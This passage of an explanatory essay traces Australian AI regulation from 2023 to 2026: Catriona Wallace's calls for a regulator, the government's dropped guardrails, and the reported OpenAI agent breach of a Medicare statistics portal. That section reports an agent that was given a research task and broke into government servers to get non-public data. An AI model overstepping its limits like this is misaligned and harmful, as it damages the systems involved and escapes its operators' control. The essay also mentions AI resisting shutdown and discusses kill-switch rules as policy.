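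Wallace's estimate from earlier in 2023, that governments are about five years behind technology companies, fits social media better than generative AI. Australia opened its consultation six months after ChatGPT's release, and China had binding rules within nine months. The breakfast presenter told Husic that it "looks as though we're right onto it here". But Husic declined to say when regulation would follow the consultation, because he didn't want to give an "artificial or arbitrary time frame". A five-year lag from ChatGPT's release would end in November 2027, so it is too early to say that she was wrong about Australia.

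### Frameworks inside companies

Two years later, Wallace urged companies to act in a speech at an event run by SAP, which sells business software. *Dr Catriona Wallace Urges Responsible AI Leadership at SAP NOW* (Foyster, 2025) reports that she called AI "the number one existential risk we face today" and said only a small fraction of Australian organisations were equipped to use it responsibly. She wanted organisations to embed responsible AI frameworks "before the gap between use and governance becomes too wide to close".

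Wallace had told B&T that such a framework has six parts, which cover governance, data security and privacy, leadership, culture, auditing, and tools to check that a system behaves as it should. A company that did all this would probably catch a biased credit model or a leak of customer data. In her speech, Wallace went straight from the risk of extinction to proposing this framework, which would have almost no effect on that risk. An Australian retailer can audit how it uses a chatbot, but it can't find out whether the supplier's next model will resist being shut down, and it has no say in whether the supplier builds that model.

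Her own figures also suggest that companies won't adopt these frameworks unless they are forced to. She told B&T that 84 per cent of business leaders think they should practise responsible AI, but only about 26 per cent have any processes in place for it. She didn't say where the numbers came from. If they are roughly right, more than half of business leaders agree with her but have no processes in place, so more persuasion is unlikely to change what they do. Reset Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* advised the government to avoid voluntary and co-regulatory models. That may go too far, since a company that already audits its systems will find a legal duty to do so easier to meet. But an industry can also offer voluntary frameworks as a reason not to legislate. Wallace doesn't ask for legislation in the remarks Foyster quotes.

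She was firmer about children. In her October 2025 interview with Foyster, she referred to cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, and said of the companies that "there must be accountability". Foyster adds that Wallace had been working with lawmakers and Interpol for stronger global regulation. Wallace didn't say whether accountability meant fines, lawsuits or prosecutions, but any of them would be practical, because both the company and the victim can be identified. Accountability would also give developers a reason to test their products more carefully, which might help a little with larger dangers. But it comes after the harm, which would be too late for extinction, the largest danger. Preventing that requires rules that apply before a system is released.

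### Healed leaders and "maybe a year"

Wallace's 2025 book, *Rapid Transformation*, is about leaders. "Leaders must be healed, cleansed, connected, and protective," she told Foyster. She wants them to recover from personal trauma, give up addictions and destructive habits, connect with family, community and nature, and protect the vulnerable and the planet. She thinks psychedelics, taken responsibly and in the right setting, can speed up the emotional part of this process. Speakers Connect describes the book as a blend of ancient ritual, altered states of consciousness and AI.

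The idea goes back to the failure of Flamingo AI, after which Wallace turned to psychedelics. Northside Living News reported in 2023 that her first session was a seven-hour "hell ride into my shadow self" in which she saw herself as driven by ego and cut off from her children. She came to believe that such journeys would lead decision-makers to use AI for the greater good. The profile credits the experience with giving her the tools to seek more regulation.

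The programme might help where laws are weak, because a great deal then depends on the character of a few executives. A less ego-driven one might be more willing to delay a product or accept an inspector. But the programme would not remove the commercial pressure that Marks described. A chief executive who comes home from a retreat and slows down may lose customers, or the job, to someone who won't. Binding rules address that pressure by holding every competitor in the market to the same standard. The bad actors Wallace describes are also unlikely to sign up for the programme.

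It would have to work very fast, too. "We don't have decades to figure this out — we have maybe a year," she said in October 2025. That year is now over. She was giving leaders a deadline and didn't say what would happen if they missed it, so the remark isn't a failed prediction. But the deadline is hard to reconcile with the rest of her advice. Few parliaments could pass an AI law, set up a regulator and staff it within a year, and healing enough of the world's executives would surely take longer. Her 2023 timetable for a regulator was ambitious, but a government could have met it.

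The book's most unusual proposal is what Wallace calls digital animism, which extends to AI the belief that animals, rivers and other natural things have spirits. She thinks AI is evolving into a kind of new species, and told Foyster that treating it with "love, respect, and consciousness" might give people a better chance of coexisting with it. Whether AI systems could have interests that deserve respect is a serious question in philosophy, but the proposal lacks a mechanism for making AI safer. Ord's pizza robot would resist being stopped however kindly its customers treated it, because kindness doesn't change what its makers trained it to pursue.

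Digital animism is also in tension with her other demands. Wallace observes that people already talk to AI as if it were alive and form relationships with it, and the chatbots that encouraged self-harm show how dangerous such a relationship can be for a child. Encouraging people to love their chatbots could increase that danger. *Checkmate Humanity* blames organisations, not their software, for harm. Digital animism could weaken that position, because a company sued over a teenager's death would much rather have jurors see its chatbot as a member of a new species than as a faulty product.

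## Whether Australia needs a binding AI law

Wallace's demand for an AI safety regulator is based on the assumption that Australia's existing laws and agencies can't deal with AI. The government has changed its mind twice about whether they can. It proposed binding rules for high-risk AI in September 2024, dropped them in December 2025, and promised a regulator in November 2026, after an AI agent broke into a government website.

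### The case for relying on existing law

Much of the harm AI does to ordinary people is already illegal because existing laws apply whatever tool is used. The government based its National AI Plan of December 2025 on this argument. The plan's chapter on risk, *Keep Australians safe*, calls Australian law "largely technology-neutral". A Treasury review had found that people who buy AI products have the same consumer protections as people who buy anything else. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines, also oversees AI in medical devices, and it knows far more about how a heart monitor can fail than a new AI office would. The plan therefore leaves each agency in charge of AI in its own field.

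In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, urged it to pause work on mandatory rules until it had finished looking for gaps in existing law. The commission said the government should write rules specifically for AI only as a last resort. It estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the economy over a decade and warned that badly designed regulation could hold back adoption.

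The Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, has a similar estimate of up to $115 billion by 2030. But Husic quoted it in September 2024 while proposing mandatory rules, which he expected to build trust and so increase the use of AI (*Press conference on AI guardrails policy*). Both figures are estimates of what AI might be worth, not of what a law would cost. That cost would depend on how many companies would avoid AI because of the rules and how many customers would accept it because of them.

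### The case for a new law

Before the 2025 federal election, Australians for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 letter to Husic, published another open letter. The group asked the next government for an independent AI safety institute and an AI act with mandatory guardrails for companies that develop or deploy AI. The best argument for such an act is that existing law mostly applies after something has gone wrong, and to whoever was using the system.

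Existing law also works badly when victims don't know they have been harmed. Professor Davis says in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* that much automated decision-making is invisible, and that people may not know a company used their data to refuse them a service. People who don't know this can hardly complain to a regulator. Fixing the problem doesn't require a new law for every use of AI. The existing agencies could audit companies without waiting for complaints, if they had the staff and powers.

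Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, wants to go beyond fines and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable. "These companies are incredibly wealthy, and it's almost impossible to fine them enough," he told the Guardian, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). If he is right, the power to take a model off the Australian market would matter more to Wallace's regulator than the power to fine.

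The defenders of existing law have the better argument on loans, hiring and medical devices, because agencies that understand the work already exist. Their argument is much weaker for the developers of the most advanced models, who fall outside every agency's field. A narrow law for those developers would fill that gap without imposing new duties on every business that uses a chatbot.

### How the government proposed guardrails and dropped them

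The government first responded to its 2023 consultation in January 2024. Husic announced in *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible* that the government was considering mandatory guardrails in high-risk settings, where harm might be hard to reverse, and would leave most low-risk uses alone. Meanwhile, companies would get a voluntary safety standard. The response did not include the regulator Wallace had asked for a few months earlier.

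In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails that would have required organisations to assess and manage risks, test their systems, tell people when they were dealing with AI, and let people challenge decisions that affected them. A person would also have had to be able to take over from the system at any moment. Husic compared this with the "kill switch" that other governments were discussing. He gave hiring as an example of high-risk use and thought generative AI was more likely than other kinds of AI to count as high-risk.

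The guardrails came closest to what Wallace wanted of anything the government proposed before 2026. They were binding, and they covered human control, the subject of her most serious warning. Their scope was also clearer than what she had described to The Latch. But the government hadn't decided who would enforce them or whether there would be fines. It was still choosing between amending existing laws, passing a framework law and writing an Australian AI act.

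Husic also released a survey in which about 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but fewer than a third followed best practice. These numbers are close to those Wallace had given B&T without citing a source. Husic hoped the voluntary standard would narrow the gap while the government worked on the mandatory rules.

The government never finished its proposed mandatory guardrails. Husic left the portfolio in May 2025, and in November his successor, Tim Ayres, announced an AI Safety Institute instead. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton gave the institute the job of evaluating what new AI systems can do and sharing the information. The National AI Plan followed in December, built on existing law and without mandatory guardrails. In April, the Australian Government (2026) kept to this approach in its response to a Senate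 inquiry, promising "ongoing review and adaptation of laws".

The institute received $29.9 million. It tests AI systems, advises ministers and helps existing regulators, but it can't order a company to hand over a model or withdraw one. It has some of the expertise that Wallace said governments lacked, but not the authority she wanted a regulator to have. It is also part of the industry department, so it isn't the independent body requested in the 2025 letter.

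### The change of July 2026

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese moved back towards binding rules on 15 July 2026. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026), he promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with a bill early in 2027, and set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate them. The law firm Baker McKenzie called the speech a significant shift from the plan published seven months earlier.

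Some of Albanese's reasoning resembled Wallace's. He asked his audience to imagine the world had acted on social media a decade sooner. He also didn't want Australia to become "the last link of the digital supply chain", much as she had warned of a "backwater country". There is no evidence that he got either idea from her, and both are common in Australian politics.

The standards had little to do with Wallace's main fear. Most of the detail covered where companies could build data centres, how much power and water they could use, and how artists would keep control of their work. Albanese mentioned national security and the risks chatbots pose to children, but he did not announce any duty for developers to keep their systems under control. He also ruled out legislating for "every possible eventuality or risk", because he thought Australia might then miss out on investment altogether.

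Five days later, Rowland, Wells and colleagues set out five areas for reform in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. The most important was a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to design safe products and address likely harms in advance. This would provide some of the accountability Wallace had demanded over chatbots that encouraged self-harm, and it would apply before a child was hurt. The ministers also wanted better rules for automated decisions by federal agencies, the problem behind Robodebt. The other priorities were privacy, safety at work, and consumer risks such as prices based on surveillance of shoppers.

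On 20 August parliament appointed a joint committee on AI to examine, among other things, whether existing laws were adequate. By then OpenAI had known for at least eight days about an event that was the best test of that question, but nobody had told the Australian government.

### The Medicare breach

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Services Australia, the agency that runs it, publishes statistics through an online portal. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal system without a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from another health agency, the agent found a way to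 make the Medicare server carry out its instructions. It retrieved public and non-public data, including parts of the server's program files and settings.

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. The breach still matters to the argument about AI law because the agent was given an ordinary research task and broke into a government computer to complete it, without anyone telling it to hack anything. This is a small example of unaligned AI, and it happened on an Australian server even though the model wasn't on sale in Australia.

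It isn't clear that OpenAI's breach broke any Australian law, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Commonwealth Criminal Code bans unauthorised access to restricted data, but the basic offence requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. The Privacy Act's reporting duty covers serious breaches of personal information, so it probably didn't apply either. Bot Mutiny says OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

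The claim that technology-neutral law is enough faces a serious problem, because a ban on hacking still assumes a hacker with intentions, even if it mentions no particular technology. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, made the point with a comparison to guns, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the breach until about 92 days after it happened, and an AI regulator could have shortened only part of that delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach, which its security team had recorded by 12 August while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and it took nine more days for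 the news to reach the Prime Minister's office and the institute.

A legal duty to report within, for example, three days would have removed most of OpenAI's 29-day wait. A regulator with a staffed reporting line might also have saved most of the nine days inside the government. Neither would have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner. A law meant to do that would have to make companies monitor their agents during training and internal testing, because a check before public release would come too late.

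Defenders of existing law can fairly reply that an AI regulator wouldn't have fixed the website. A human hacker could have used the same flaw, and better security would have kept both out. But Bot Mutiny reports that the agent also reached three other systems. Making companies control their experiments would be better than expecting every website owner to withstand them.

### The regulator Albanese promised

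Shortly after the breach became public, Pearlman (2026) reported that experts were calling for stronger regulation, in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. The joint committee sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies could see the models early, a condition that would not cover models trained abroad.

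Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had apologised to the committee earlier that month and said the company would support mandatory incident reporting. Walsh wrote in the Guardian that the members had been too gentle with Kwon. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes the awkward session that followed, at which the deputy chair demanded to know why Walsh hadn't sent the members tougher questions.

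On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six standards the regulator would enforce. AI companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage major risks, report cybersecurity incidents, allow independent assessment of their models, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments and the regulator could penalise companies that refused them, so the institute would no longer have to rely on goodwill.

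The regulator that Albanese announced is essentially what Wallace asked for in 2023, with the powers and scope she left out. She wanted a regulator by late 2026, and the announcement came just in time, but the regulator doesn't exist yet. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and hasn't set the penalties. Ministers presented the decision as a response to the OpenAI breach, and no source says Wallace had a part in it.

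The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, though several commit it only to considering a measure. One is a new crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from doing harm. This would deal with the weakness in the hacking law, because prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Another recommendation would protect companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. The two could conflict, since a company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report. Parliament could limit the problem by protecting companies over incidents they report on time and punishing them for any they hide.

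Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but told the *Australian Financial Review* that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wants companies to train models in Australia and sees the country's copyright arrangements as the main barrier. Hosting the data centres used for training would give a regulator more to inspect, but a government competing for them also has a reason to regulate their owners lightly. The regulator's authority would not depend on hosting them, because *The New Indian Express* reports that the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia.

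The regulator will also need people who can judge whether a test of an advanced model is any good. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers. People with this skill are scarce, and AI companies can pay them far more than a public agency can.

The joint committee's final report, in late November, made more than 40 recommendations, including an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee to watch the technology. None of them is law yet, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes. The bill will have to define "managing major risks". The guardrails the government abandoned in 2025 explicitly stated that a person must be able to take over from an AI system. The six standards of 2026 target the right companies, but none yet requires developers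 to be able to switch their systems off.
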